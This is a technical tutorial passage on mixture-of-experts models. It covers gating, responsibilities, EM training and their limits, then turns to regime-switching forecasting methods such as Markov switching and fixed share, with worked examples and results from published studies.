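$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Bigl(y - \sum_k g_k\mu_k\Bigr)^2 \qquad E_{\text{select}} = \sum_k g_k (y-\mu_k)^2$$

$$E_{\text{mix}} = -\log\sum_k g_k\, e^{-(y-\mu_k)^2/2}$$

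Suppose the outcome is 1, two experts predict 0.8 and 3, and the gate weights them equally.

The blend error depends only on the weighted average, which is 1.9. Since that is too high, training lowers both predictions, including the 0.8 that was already too low. If the experts predicted −1 and 3, the blend error would be zero even though each was wrong by 2. Each expert learns to cancel the others' errors, so the system tends to use many experts for every input.

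The selection error treats the gate weights as the probabilities of picking each expert and averages the squared errors, which gives 2.02 here. Each expert must now predict the whole outcome, so training moves the 0.8 up towards 1. Shifting gate weight to any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average lowers the selection error. The selection error exceeds the blend error by the spread of the predictions, just as the average squared error of an ensemble's members exceeds that of the ensemble. Here the spread is 1.21, so the blend error is 2.02 − 1.21 = 0.81. Minimising the blend error therefore encourages experts to disagree on the same input, which minimising the selection error does not.

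The mixture error is the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, of a model in which the gate picks an expert at random and the outcome is that expert's prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Jacobs and colleagues found that the selection error worked but the mixture error worked better.

### Responsibility

The gradient of the mixture error explains why. Write $S$ for the sum inside the logarithm. Changing $\mu_k$ affects only one term of $S$, whose derivative is $g_k e^{-(y-\mu_k)^2/2}(y-\mu_k)$. Since the derivative of $-\log S$ is $-1/S$ times the derivative of $S$,

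$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{mix}}}{\partial \mu_k} = -h_k\,(y-\mu_k), \qquad h_k = \frac{g_k\, e^{-(y-\mu_k)^2/2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-(y-\mu_j)^2/2}}$$

The factor $h_k$ is expert $k$'s responsibility for the example. By Bayes' rule, it is the probability that expert $k$ produced the outcome, with the gate weight as the prior probability. In the example, the exponentials are 0.980 for the prediction of 0.8 and 0.135 for the prediction of 3. With equal gate weights, the responsibilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

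Under the selection error, the corresponding gradient is $-2g_k(y-\mu_k)$, which depends on the gate weight but not on how well the expert did compared with the others. Suppose two experts with equal gate weights initially miss an outcome by 2 and 3. The selection error pulls them towards the outcome with strengths 2 and 3, so the worse expert moves more. Their responsibilities are 0.92 and 0.08, so the mixture error pulls with strengths 1.85 and 0.23. The better expert then moves much further, and its small early advantage grows into a specialism.

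The gate also learns from the responsibilities. If it computes its weights from scores $s_k$ through a softmax, the gradient for each score is $g_k - h_k$, so training moves the weights towards the responsibilities. In the first example, the weight of the better expert rises from 0.5 towards 0.88. The gate has to learn to predict the responsibilities from the input alone, because they depend on the outcome, which is unknown when the model makes a prediction.

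### The vowel experiments

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 men, women and children. The inputs were two formants (resonance frequencies) of each vowel. The vowels form two pairs, and the two vowels within each pair overlap. Each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. The comparison networks had one hidden layer and about as many parameters as the mixtures. All the systems were trained on 50 speakers until they reached the same average squared error, then tested on the other 25.

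| System | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| Mixture, 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures needed about half as many passes but were no more accurate. Jacobs and colleagues explain that small changes in the class boundaries did not affect which examples the systems got wrong. The speed advantage is over gradient descent with a fixed step size and none of the usual techniques for accelerating it.

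The experiment is more informative about how the experts specialised. At first, all the experts moved towards the same line, the best one for a single expert handling all four vowels. Then small differences between them grew, and some experts learned to separate one pair of vowels while others learned to separate the other pair. In every run, only two or three experts ended with gate weights noticeably above zero.

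In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) used a harder version of the task, with ten vowels, and tested on speakers left out of training. With only the formants as input, the mixtures had an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 23.3% for the single networks. The single networks had an error rate of 21.8% even on their training data, so the problem was a failure to find a good solution rather than overfitting. Part of the mixtures' advantage may therefore reflect how hard such networks were to train in 1990.

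Nowlan and Hinton also varied the gate's inputs. When the gate received only formants, it divided the sounds by tongue position, and one expert always handled all four front vowels. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, it divided the speakers instead. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. The same data can produce quite different specialisms, depending on which distinctions the gate's inputs allow.

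### The softmax gate

The usual gate computes a linear score for each expert, $s_k(x) = v_k^\top x + b_k$, and turns the scores into weights with the same softmax that a classifier applies to its logits.

With two experts, the first expert's weight depends only on the difference between the scores, and is $g_1(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$. The experts have equal weight where the scores are equal, which is a point for one input, a straight line for two and a flat surface for more.

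The size of the gate's parameters determines how sharply it divides the inputs between the experts. At $x = 1$, the first expert's weight is 0.73 if the score difference is $x$ and 0.99995 if it is $10x$. If the difference is zero for every input, both weights are 0.5 and the mixture becomes a fixed average, like an ensemble.

Jordan and Jacobs (1993) point out in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* that dividing the data generally makes estimates more variable, since each expert has fewer examples to learn from. A soft boundary lessens this problem compared with a sharp one, because the experts on both sides learn from the examples near it.

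### Training by expectation-maximisation

If each training example came with a label naming the expert that produced it, training would be straightforward. One would fit each expert to its own examples and train the gate as a classifier that predicts the label from the input. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, replaces the missing labels with probabilities and repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Compute every expert's responsibility for every example, using the current experts and gate.
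2. **Maximisation.** Refit each expert with the examples weighted by its responsibilities, and refit the gate with the responsibilities as its target probabilities.

For linear experts with Gaussian noise, refitting an expert is a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution. Refitting the gate takes a few iterations of a standard method for logistic regression.

Suppose two experts ignore the input and predict 0.8 and 3, with equal gate weights and a fixed variance of 1, and the outcomes are 1, 1.2 and 3.5. In one round of fitting, the first expert's responsibilities for these outcomes are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.03. Its new prediction is the average of the outcomes weighted by its responsibilities, which is 1.14. The second expert's new prediction, calculated the same way, is 2.94. If the gate also ignores the input, the first expert's new weight is its average responsibility, 0.58.

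No round of EM can lower the likelihood of the training data. Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, prove that a version with a single update of the gate per round converges to a local maximum. The proof assumes that the data come from a mixture of experts, that the sample is large enough, and that training starts in a region around the maximum where the log-likelihood is concave. This maximum may not be the highest, so different starting values can lead to different divisions of the inputs.

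Xu, Jordan and Hinton (1994) changed the mathematical form of the gate in *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* so that EM no longer needs a step size, and reported faster convergence.

### Hierarchies of experts

*Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) introduced the idea of arranging experts in a tree. A gate at the top divides the inputs into broad regions, and gates below divide those further. An expert's total weight is the product of the weights on the path to it. If the top gate gives a branch 0.6 and the next gate gives an expert 0.7 within that branch, the expert's total weight is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

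Jordan and Jacobs tested EM on a tree of 16 linear experts that predicted the accelerations of a simulated four-joint robot arm from its positions, velocities and torques. They used 15,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing. The table gives the error relative to always predicting the average acceleration.

| Method | Relative error | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 0.31 | 1 |
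| Best decision tree | 0.13 | – |
| Tree of experts, trained by EM | 0.10 | 35 |
| Single network, gradient descent | 0.09 | 5,500 |

The tree of experts was about as accurate as the network and needed far fewer passes. The saving in computation was smaller than the number of passes suggests, because each EM pass solves a full set of regression problems. EM was also more reliable. All ten of its runs reached a reasonable error, but only five of the ten network runs did, and the table omits the five that failed. The failures disappeared when the network updated its weights after each example instead of after each full pass.

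### Experts that stop learning

An expert with almost no gate weight gets almost no training. Suppose the gate gives one expert a weight of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the first expert's prediction is off by 1 while the second's is exact. The second expert's responsibility is still only 0.016, so it learns very little from the example and its gate weight barely rises.

This process left most experts unused in the vowel experiments, but it did no harm there. Nowlan and Hinton credit it with part of the mixtures' success on new speakers, because the final mixture often had fewer than half the effective parameters it started with. In the worst case, though, one expert receives all the data, and the mixture is effectively a single model. In a tree, a gate near the top can cut off an entire branch. Large language models that send each input to only a few experts need extra measures to keep all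 their experts in use.

Starting the experts with identical weights and equal gate weights is also a problem. They then have the same responsibility for every example, so they receive the same updates and stay identical. Nowlan and Hinton therefore gave the experts different random weights, while still starting the gate with equal ones.

If the experts also learn their variances, the likelihood has no upper limit, because one expert can pass exactly through a single training example and shrink its variance towards zero while another expert fits the other examples. Setting a minimum variance prevents this.

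### The predictive distribution

With a learned mean $\mu_k(x)$ and variance $\sigma_k^2(x)$ for each expert, the predictive distribution is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\ \mu_k(x),\ \sigma_k^2(x)\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Its mean and variance follow from the same formulas as an ensemble's, with the gate weights in place of equal ones.

Suppose the gate weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the means 0 and 10, and both variances 1. The combined mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The spread of the means is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, and adding the average variance of 1 gives a total variance of 10.

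A single Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 10 describes this prediction badly. It gives a 23% probability to outcomes between 3 and 7, where the mixture gives about 0.1%, and 1.3% to outcomes above 8, where the mixture gives 9.8%. If high outcomes are floods or equipment failures, the Gaussian understates their risk by a factor of seven.

Checking coverage would not expose the problem, because if the mixture is correct, the Gaussian's 90% interval, from −4.2 to 6.2, does contain 90% of outcomes. But it contains nearly every outcome from the first expert and almost none from the second. Two separate intervals, from −2.1 to 2.1 and from 9.6 to 10.4, also contain 90% of outcomes, with less than half the total width. The mixture also has a better expected negative log-likelihood, 1.74 compared with 2.57 for the Gaussian.

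### Related models

Several other models also average predictive distributions. They differ in where the weights come from and in what each component learns.

| Model | Weights | What each component learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Fixed, usually equal | The whole task, separately |
| Switching regression | Learned, same for every input | The examples it is responsible for |
| Mixture of experts | Computed from the input by a gate | The examples it is responsible for |
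| Mixture density network | Computed from the input | The examples it is responsible for, using shared layers |
| Bayesian model averaging | Probability of each model given all the training data | The whole task, separately |

Switching regression, an older statistical model, chooses between regression lines at random, regardless of the input. Jordan and Xu place it at one end of a range, where the components overlap everywhere, and decision trees at the other, where they do not overlap. Mixtures of experts cover the range in between.

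A mixture density network is a single network that outputs the mixing weights, means and variances of all the components. With five Gaussian components and one outcome to predict, it has 15 outputs. It uses the same formulas for the predictive distribution and the loss as a mixture of experts. But its components share most of the network's parameters, so the interference that separate experts were meant to avoid can occur. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters, which makes this network a natural choice when the aim is to describe an outcome with several likely values rather than to find separate subtasks.

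Bayesian model averaging differs more deeply, because it assumes that one model produced all the data and that only its identity is unknown. For training examples $t = 1, \dots, n$ and prior model probabilities $w_k$, the two likelihoods are

$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k \prod_t p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}_{\text{model averaging}} \qquad \underbrace{\prod_t \sum_k g_k(x_t)\, p_k(y_t \mid x_t)}_{\text{mixture of experts}}$$

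Model averaging assumes that one model generated all the examples, so its likelihood sums over models outside the product over examples. A mixture puts the sum inside the product, so each example can come from a different expert. Suppose two models start with equal probability and one gives the observed outcomes a likelihood 10% higher per example (geometric mean). After 100 examples, the odds in its favour are $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000 to 1, and the averaged prediction is almost entirely that model's. This is the right result if one model is true for all inputs, but if each is right for half of them, averaging gives almost no weight to a model that a gate would have used.

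The two approaches can be combined by averaging over mixtures with different numbers of experts. Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, prove that the posterior probability of the true number of experts approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof covers almost all possible true models under the prior, but nobody can check whether a particular model is an exception. They also tested a method that needs less computation and approximates how well a mixture with each number of experts explains the data. With 500 examples from two or three true experts, it chose the right number in 73% to 84% of simulations and too many in the rest.

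### Recovering the experts and the gate

A mixture can predict well even if its experts differ from the true ones. Adding the same amount to every gate score leaves the weights unchanged, and the numbering of the experts is arbitrary. Bariletto and colleagues show that, apart from these ambiguities and under mild conditions, only one combination of gate and experts produces a given predictive distribution, so one can in principle recover that combination from enough data.

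The amount of data needed depends strongly on whether the fitted model has more experts than the true model. The table shows how much more data is needed to halve the error, calculated from the proved rates and ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Error shrinks like | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution, even with too many experts | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Experts and gate, right number of experts | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
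| A true expert fitted by several copies, suitable nonlinear form | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| A true linear expert fitted by two copies | $n^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| A true linear expert fitted by three copies | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times |

The rates for duplicated linear experts come from earlier work that Bariletto and colleagues cite. Duplicates slow learning because their errors can cancel. If two equally weighted copies of an expert are off by $\delta$ in opposite directions, the predictive distribution changes only by order $\delta^2$, so the error is hard to detect from the data. Learning is even slower with linear experts because changing an expert's slope can have almost the same effect as changing its intercept and the gate together.

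All these results assume that the data come from a softmax-gated mixture with Gaussian noise. Even when they do, interpreting the experts as distinct regimes may require far more data than making good predictions, and adding spare experts as a precaution makes the interpretation harder.

Replacing the softmax gate with one based on the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ may reduce the data needed to estimate the model's parameters. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) fits three or four experts to data simulated from two. The parameter error shrank roughly like $n^{-0.5}$ with the sigmoid gate and $n^{-0.3}$ with the softmax gate, where $n$ is the number of samples. At these rates, halving the error would take about four times as much data with the sigmoid gate and ten times as much with the softmax gate. The simulation used a case already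 known to be slow for softmax gates, and the paper measured the two errors differently, so the results do not show that sigmoid gates are generally better.

### When the gate cannot draw the boundary

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the model is correct and examines how well the best available gate can do. Suppose two experts each contribute 0.01 to the mean squared error from their own half of the inputs and would contribute 1 from the other half. A gate that always picks the right expert has a total error of 0.02. The paper's bound shows that no fixed weighting of the same two experts can have a total error below about 0.20.

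More experts allow a finer division, but the benefit can be small when there are many inputs. For experts that each predict a constant, He and colleagues bound the worst-case error for a function of limited steepness. With one input and one expert active at a time, ten experts reduce the bound to a tenth of its value for a single constant, but with ten inputs, halving the bound takes 1,024 experts. The gate also becomes harder to learn as experts are added, since the part of their error bound that comes from learning it grows slightly faster than the number of experts. They derive that error bound for a procedure that averages over a grid of possible gates, which is a theoretical benchmark rather than a practical training method.

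A linear gate can make errors that no amount of data will remove. Suppose one expert is right inside a circle and another outside it. Along a line through the centre, the correct choice changes from outer to inner and back to outer. The difference between two linear scores changes sign at most once along a line, so a linear gate cannot make both changes. He and colleagues prove that its error in assigning inputs to these experts stays above a fixed level, even if inputs close to the circle are ignored. A gate with quadratic scores can represent the circle, and its error away from the boundary can become arbitrarily small as its parameters grow in magnitude.

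This failure can look like noise in the outcome. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the centre, half of them inside the circle, with outcomes near 0 inside and near 10 outside. The best linear gate then gives both experts a weight of 0.5 everywhere. Its predictions are calibrated overall, because half the outcomes fall near each value. But if each expert's variance is 1, the mixture's variance is 26 for every input, whereas a better gate would bring it close to 1. More data of the same kind would not reduce the mixture's variance.

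Adding experts is one way around the problem. Several copies of the outer expert can surround the circle, each handling the inputs beyond one side of a polygon. Linear scores can produce this division, but each copy has to learn the same relation from its own share of the data.

He and colleagues compared three kinds of gate in simulations with known boundaries. The kernel gate stores weights at points on a grid and interpolates between them, so it can follow boundaries of almost any shape. The table gives the average squared distance between the estimated and true gate weights. The simulations used 400 examples for the first two boundaries and 1,000 for the irregular one.

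| Gate | Linear boundary | Quadratic boundary | Irregular boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.322 |
| Quadratic | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.339 |
| Kernel | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.266 |

The gate that matched the boundary did best each time. On the linear boundary, the more flexible kernel gate had five times the error of the linear gate. On the irregular boundary, even the kernel gate was far from the truth, and doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 examples barely helped. In practice, nobody knows the shape of the boundary in advance, so He and colleagues propose choosing the type of gate by its performance on held-out data. They prove that choosing among $L$ types this way adds an error of order only $(\log L)/n$, but the chosen gate cannot be better than the best of the $L$.

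## Regimes: when different conditions call for different models

A gate can only separate cases that differ in its inputs. In many forecasting problems, the inputs contain little information about the conditions that matter, such as investor sentiment or the wear on a machine. A model then has to infer those conditions from past outcomes.

### What counts as a regime

A regime is a set of conditions under which one relation between inputs and outcomes, or one noise level, holds. If $s$ is the current regime, the outcome is

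$$y = f_s(x) + \sigma_s\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Two regimes can differ in the function $f$, in the noise level $\sigma$ or in both.

Suppose a town's electricity demand rises by 10 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls on working days, and by 6 on holidays. Working days and holidays are then two regimes. If temperature is the only input, a working day and a holiday at 5 degrees have the same input value even though they belong to different regimes. Cold days and mild days are two clusters of inputs, but they belong to one regime if the same line fits both. The same is true of readings from two data sources, such as two substations.

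A relation can also drift gradually. As households install electric heating, the slope might rise from 10 to 10.1 and then 10.2. A fixed set of relations can only approximate this drift, and unlike the holiday relation, which returns every year, the old relation may never return.

Researchers do not always distinguish clusters from regimes. *NEST* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides a dataset into "operational regimes" by clustering it on statistical properties, then weights the experts partly by how close an input is to each cluster's centre. By the definition above, these clusters count as regimes only once someone shows that they follow different relations. One way to check is to train a model on each cluster, with equal amounts of data, and see whether each model predicts its own cluster better than the other models do.

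### Inferring the regime from the inputs

*Nonlinear gated experts for time series* (Weigend, Mangeas and Srivastava, 1995) applied the mixture of experts to forecasting. Both the gate and the experts are nonlinear networks, and their inputs are usually recent values of the series. During training, each gate weight $g_k(x)$ moves towards expert $k$'s responsibility. After training, the weights depend only on the current input, so the latest forecast errors do not affect them.

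The gate can't tell which regime applies if the inputs contain no information about it. Suppose two regimes are equally common and $x$ has the same distribution in both, but the outcome is $x$ plus noise in one and $-x$ plus noise in the other. The gate can do no better than give each expert a weight of 0.5. At $x = 1$, the mixture then predicts an outcome near 1 or near −1 with equal probability, which is calibrated but not very useful. Giving the gate past pairs of inputs and outcomes would solve the problem if regimes last a while, but the modeller has to think to include them.

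### Inferring the regime from the previous one

Hidden Markov switching assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one. It uses a table of transition probabilities, where $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$. The model starts each step with a weight $g_t(j)$ for each regime and updates it twice:

$$h_t(j) = \frac{g_t(j)\,p_j(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_i g_t(i)\,p_i(y_t \mid x_t)} \qquad\qquad g_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i h_t(i)\,a_{ij}$$

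The first update uses the new outcome to revise the weights by Bayes' rule. The second allows for a switch before the next step.

In the example with $x$ and $-x$, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each regime continues with probability 0.98. Just after a switch, the model gives the new regime a weight of about 0.02, so it gets the first case wrong. If that case has $x = 1$ and an outcome of −1, the outcome is about 3,000 times as likely under the new regime. The new regime's weight rises to 0.98, then falls to 0.96 for the next case because the regime may switch again.

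When regimes differ mainly in noise, the evidence builds up more slowly. Weigend and Shi (1998), in *Predicting Daily Probability Distributions of S&P500 Returns*, simulated a series with two regimes, whose noise levels were 0.8 and 0.5. If both experts predict zero, an outcome of 1.6 is 14 times as likely under the noisier regime, so one large movement is strong evidence for it. An outcome of exactly zero is only 1.6 times as likely under the quieter regime, so it takes several small movements to infer that the quieter regime has returned.

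In the same simulation, each value also depended on the previous one, with a coefficient of 0.5 in the noisy regime and −0.3 in the quiet one. Weigend and Shi used 10,000 points to fit a hidden Markov model and a gated model with the same kind of experts. The gate received the latest value and a running average of squared values, which gives some indication of the noise level.

| Quantity | True value | Markov switching | Gated experts |
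|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, noisy regime | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.466 |
| Coefficient, quiet regime | −0.300 | −0.269 | 0.003 |
| Noise, noisy regime | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.867 |
| Noise, quiet regime | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.528 |

The gated model failed entirely to capture the relation in the quiet regime. Its squared error on new data was 0.886 times that of always predicting the mean, compared with 0.826 times for the Markov model. However, the difference in likelihood was not significant, and the simulation gave the Markov model an advantage because the data came from a process with exactly its structure.

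Markov switching also works poorly in some conditions. If each case's regime is drawn independently, knowing the previous regime doesn't help. If outcomes arrive late, as when a bank learns of a default years after making the loan, the weights are out of date. A Markov model with fixed transition probabilities also can't predict the regime changes that come with public holidays, which a gate with calendar data could. Weigend and Shi mention an earlier model by Bengio and Bengio in which the transition probabilities can vary, so the two approaches can be combined.

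### Inferring the regime from recent errors

Online reweighting keeps one weight per expert and lowers the weights of experts that have just done badly. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed methods of this kind for cases where the best expert changes over time. In their fixed-share method, as Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, present it, each of $K$ experts has a loss $L_t(k)$ at step $t$, and the weights change as follows:

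$$h_t(k) = \frac{g_t(k)\,e^{-\eta L_t(k)}}{\sum_j g_t(j)\,e^{-\eta L_t(j)}} \qquad\qquad g_{t+1}(k) = (1-\alpha)\,h_t(k) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights react to losses. The second formula divides a share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among the experts, so that no expert's weight becomes negligible.

Without this sharing, the method reacts very slowly after a long regime. Suppose there are two experts, the learning rate is 1, and the expert suited to the current regime has a loss lower by 0.1 per case. After 100 cases in one regime, the other expert needs 100 cases in its own regime to get back to half the weight. With sharing at $\alpha = 0.01$, it needs 24, which is still too slow if regimes last only 20 cases.

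If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\eta = 1$, the first formula is the same as the Markov model's. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) shows that fixed share is a hidden Markov model that switches at a fixed rate and is equally likely to switch to any expert. A trained Markov model can also learn, for example, that a crash tends to follow a boom. Fixed share needs no training, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes.

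The guarantee compares its total loss with that of someone who knew in advance when to switch and which expert to use. For 1,000 cases with four switches and four experts, the extra loss under Koolen and van Erven's bound is at most 33 nats in total if $\alpha$ matches the true switching rate, and about 70 if $\alpha$ is 0.05. The comparison is only with the available experts, so if they are all poor, the forecasts will be poor too, even though the guarantee holds.

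Fixed share also keeps no lasting record of which experts were useful, so when a regime returns, its expert starts again from a small weight. Bousquet and Warmuth's method gives some of the shared weight to experts that did well earlier. With 1,000 experts and 100 switches, where only three experts are ever best, this reduces the part of the bound for identifying the right experts from about 698 nats to 130. The part for locating the switches roughly doubles, so the method is most useful when there are many experts and few regimes.

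### A regime that training never covered

None of these methods has an expert for a regime that was absent from its data. The weights still add up to 1, so the method predicts with some combination of its existing experts. Suppose two experts predict 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is 5. The outcome is five standard deviations from both predictions, yet each expert gets a responsibility of 0.5, as it might if it were merely unclear which of the two regimes held.

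Both unnormalised likelihoods are tiny, so a system that monitors them can detect that no expert fits, but only after outcomes arrive. *The Gated Experts Network and Time Series Prediction* (Bron and Zijlstra, 1998) describes a system by Kehagias and Petridis that sets aside data that no expert fits and later trains a new expert on them. This can work if the new regime lasts long enough, but it doesn't help in a brief crisis, and it may create an expert for a batch of faulty measurements.

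### Weigend's three series

The 1996 article *Time series analysis and prediction using gated experts* tests the gated method on three series. The first is synthetic and switches at random between two processes. Bron and Zijlstra give the equations:

$$x_{t+1} = 1 - 2x_t^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{t+1} = \tanh(-1.2\,x_t + \varepsilon_t)$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 0.1, and the process switches with probability 0.02 at each step. The two processes look much alike when plotted over time, but the gate's inputs, the last two values, carry information about the regime. If the earlier value was 0.5, the first process gives exactly 0.5 next and the second gives something near −0.54. Only pairs of values near the points where the two curves cross are ambiguous.

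The article reports that the gate discovered the correct regimes. Bron and Zijlstra tried to repeat the experiment with three experts and 1,000 training cases, expecting one expert to drop out, but this did not happen in any of their runs. In a typical run, one expert handled the noisy process and the other two split the noiseless one. The predictions were still reasonably good, which might be enough for forecasting, but anyone counting the surviving experts would have concluded that there were three regimes instead of two.

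The outcome also depended on the starting weights. In a simpler test with two well-separated groups of inputs, some runs gave each group its own expert, while others assigned all the inputs to one expert. The implementation differed from the original in some details, so these results do not refute the original one, but they show that training does not always find the right regimes.

The second series is the light intensity of a laser, from a Santa Fe Institute forecasting competition. Its oscillations grow steadily and then collapse. Rynkiewicz (1999), in *Hybrid HMM/MLP models for time series prediction*, applied Markov switching to the same series and compared the errors, again relative to the error of always predicting the mean.

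| Model | Experts | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gated experts, best result | 6 | 0.0035 |
| Markov switching | 2 | 0.0033 |
| Markov switching | 3 | 0.0046 |

The difference between 0.0033 and 0.0035 is too small to mean much on one test stretch of 1,000 points. The Markov model has a clearer advantage in needing only two experts, which corresponded to normal growth and collapse. By its transition probabilities, the growth regime lasts about 170 steps on average and the collapse regime about 40, whereas the gated model kept switching between experts. However, Rynkiewicz's cleanest division of the series used later values as well as earlier ones. With past values alone, as in real forecasting, the regimes were less distinct, although the model could still give some warning of a collapse.

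The third series is France's daily electricity demand. According to Weigend and Shi, the gate's inputs included temperature, cloud cover and days with special tariffs. A gate suits this kind of problem best, because the causes of a change in demand are known and measured. Across the three series, the article reports less overfitting than with single networks.

### Why each expert needs its own noise width

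The 1996 article credits much of this to giving each expert its own width, the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its predictive distribution. Each round of training resets it to the expert's typical error, weighted by responsibility:

$$\sigma_k^2 = \frac{\sum_t h_t(k)\,\bigl(y_t - \mu_k(x_t)\bigr)^2}{\sum_t h_t(k)}$$

Giving each expert its own width helps the model distinguish regimes. If two regimes have the same mean and differ only in noise, experts with equal widths would be indistinguishable.

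Separate noise widths also prevent overfitting. In training, each error counts in proportion to $1/\sigma_k^2$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one regime and 1 in the other, an error of 0.3 is large for the first regime but ordinary for the second, and separate widths make it count 100 times as much in the first. With one shared width, it counts the same in both, so the model tends to fit noise in the noisier regime and miss real structure in the other.

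Weigend and Shi observed that when each expert has its own width, one usually becomes much wider than the rest and accounts for the outliers, which leaves cleaner data for the others. In risk management this is better than deleting outliers, because the model still assigns some probability to extreme outcomes. But the wide expert may not correspond to any real regime.

### Regimes that differ mostly in noise

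A regime model can be useful even when it cannot predict the average outcome, as with stock returns. Weigend and Shi trained both kinds of model on daily S&P 500 returns from 1977 to 1986 and tested them on returns from March 1988 to 1997. They gave each model four experts and trained it 200 times from different starting values.

Both models' point forecasts were slightly worse than always predicting the training mean, with relative squared errors of 1.014 for the Markov model and 1.043 for the gated one. The gain was in the predictive distribution, where about 98% of the Markov models gave the test returns a higher likelihood than GARCH, a standard model in which the variance depends on its own recent value and on recent squared returns. They also beat a mixture of four Gaussians with fixed weights. The gated models varied widely in quality from run to run, and their expert weights fluctuated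 too much to show clear regimes. Weigend and Shi think that the noise made the mapping from inputs to experts hard to learn, and that past squared returns are a poor substitute for a running estimate of the current state.

The noisiest regime had a width of 1.37 and lasted about ten days on average, while the quietest had a width of 0.61. Weigend and Shi left out January 1987 to February 1988 to avoid distortions from the October 1987 crash. That was reasonable for comparing the models in ordinary conditions, but it removed the one episode that would have tested them on something close to an unseen regime.

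*DeRegiME*, a more recent model, separates the signal from its uncertainty and softly assigns each forecast to recurring regimes of uncertainty, each with its own noise process. It is meant for shifts that appear more in a forecast's errors than in its average.

### Specialists and generalists

All these methods assume that the experts are good at different things. Rajabi and Salehi (2026), in *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification*, directly varied how much the experts' strengths differed. Their experts were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a series step by step and keep a memory of it. They predicted a simulated system that had a memory of about ten steps and coefficients that changed periodically.

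They compared a learned gate, which saw the recent inputs and outputs, with an online reweighting rule. The rule subtracted a multiple of each expert's recent error from its weight, then adjusted the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. In one experiment, all the experts trained on all regimes. In the other, each expert trained on one regime and was then frozen, so only the weighting method differed. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

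| Experts | Weighting | All test cases | Just after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all regimes | Reweighting | 1.97 | 4.07 |
| Trained on all regimes | Gate | 1.67 | 3.23 |
| One regime each, frozen | Reweighting | 8.18 | 8.53 |
| One regime each, frozen | Gate | 1.61 | 3.27 |

With specialised experts, the gate's overall error was about a fifth of that from reweighting, and its error just after a switch was 2.6 times lower. With experts trained on all regimes, the gate's advantage was only 16% overall and 21% just after a switch. Rajabi and Salehi explain that those experts had become generalists, so it mattered less which one had the most weight.

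The fivefold gap opened because the error from reweighting quadrupled between the experiments. Choosing the wrong specialist adds much more error than choosing the wrong generalist. The gated model's error hardly changed, so the gap does not mean that specialisation made it better.

The reweighting method may also have been a weak baseline. With the frozen experts, its error was almost as high overall as just after a switch, which suggests that the weights never properly adapted. If the method had only been slow to react, its error should have been much lower later on. Its update rule depends on a step size chosen by hand. If two experts' errors differ by 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, each update moves only 0.0005 of the weight from one to the other. A comparison with fixed share or Markov switching would have been a harder test.

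Koolen and van Erven found a related problem with experts that keep learning while in use. They simulated ten segments of 100 outcomes each, in which the values rose at one of two rates, and gave each rate its own expert. When the experts learned from the whole series, their losses were far higher than when a fresh copy learned from each segment alone, because they also learned from segments with the other rate. But Koolen and van Erven point out that if the whole series follows one pattern, each expert should learn from all of it.

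### A gate on top of a common forecast

One compromise is to have a single model learn what all regimes share and experts learn only corrections. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) uses this design to forecast how much the prices of 1,027 US stocks would fluctuate over the next five days. Ye and Borde first trained a base network and froze it, then trained four experts to add corrections, which all started at zero. The gate's inputs were the stock's price history and two regime variables: the recent volatility of the market and that of the stock relative to the market.

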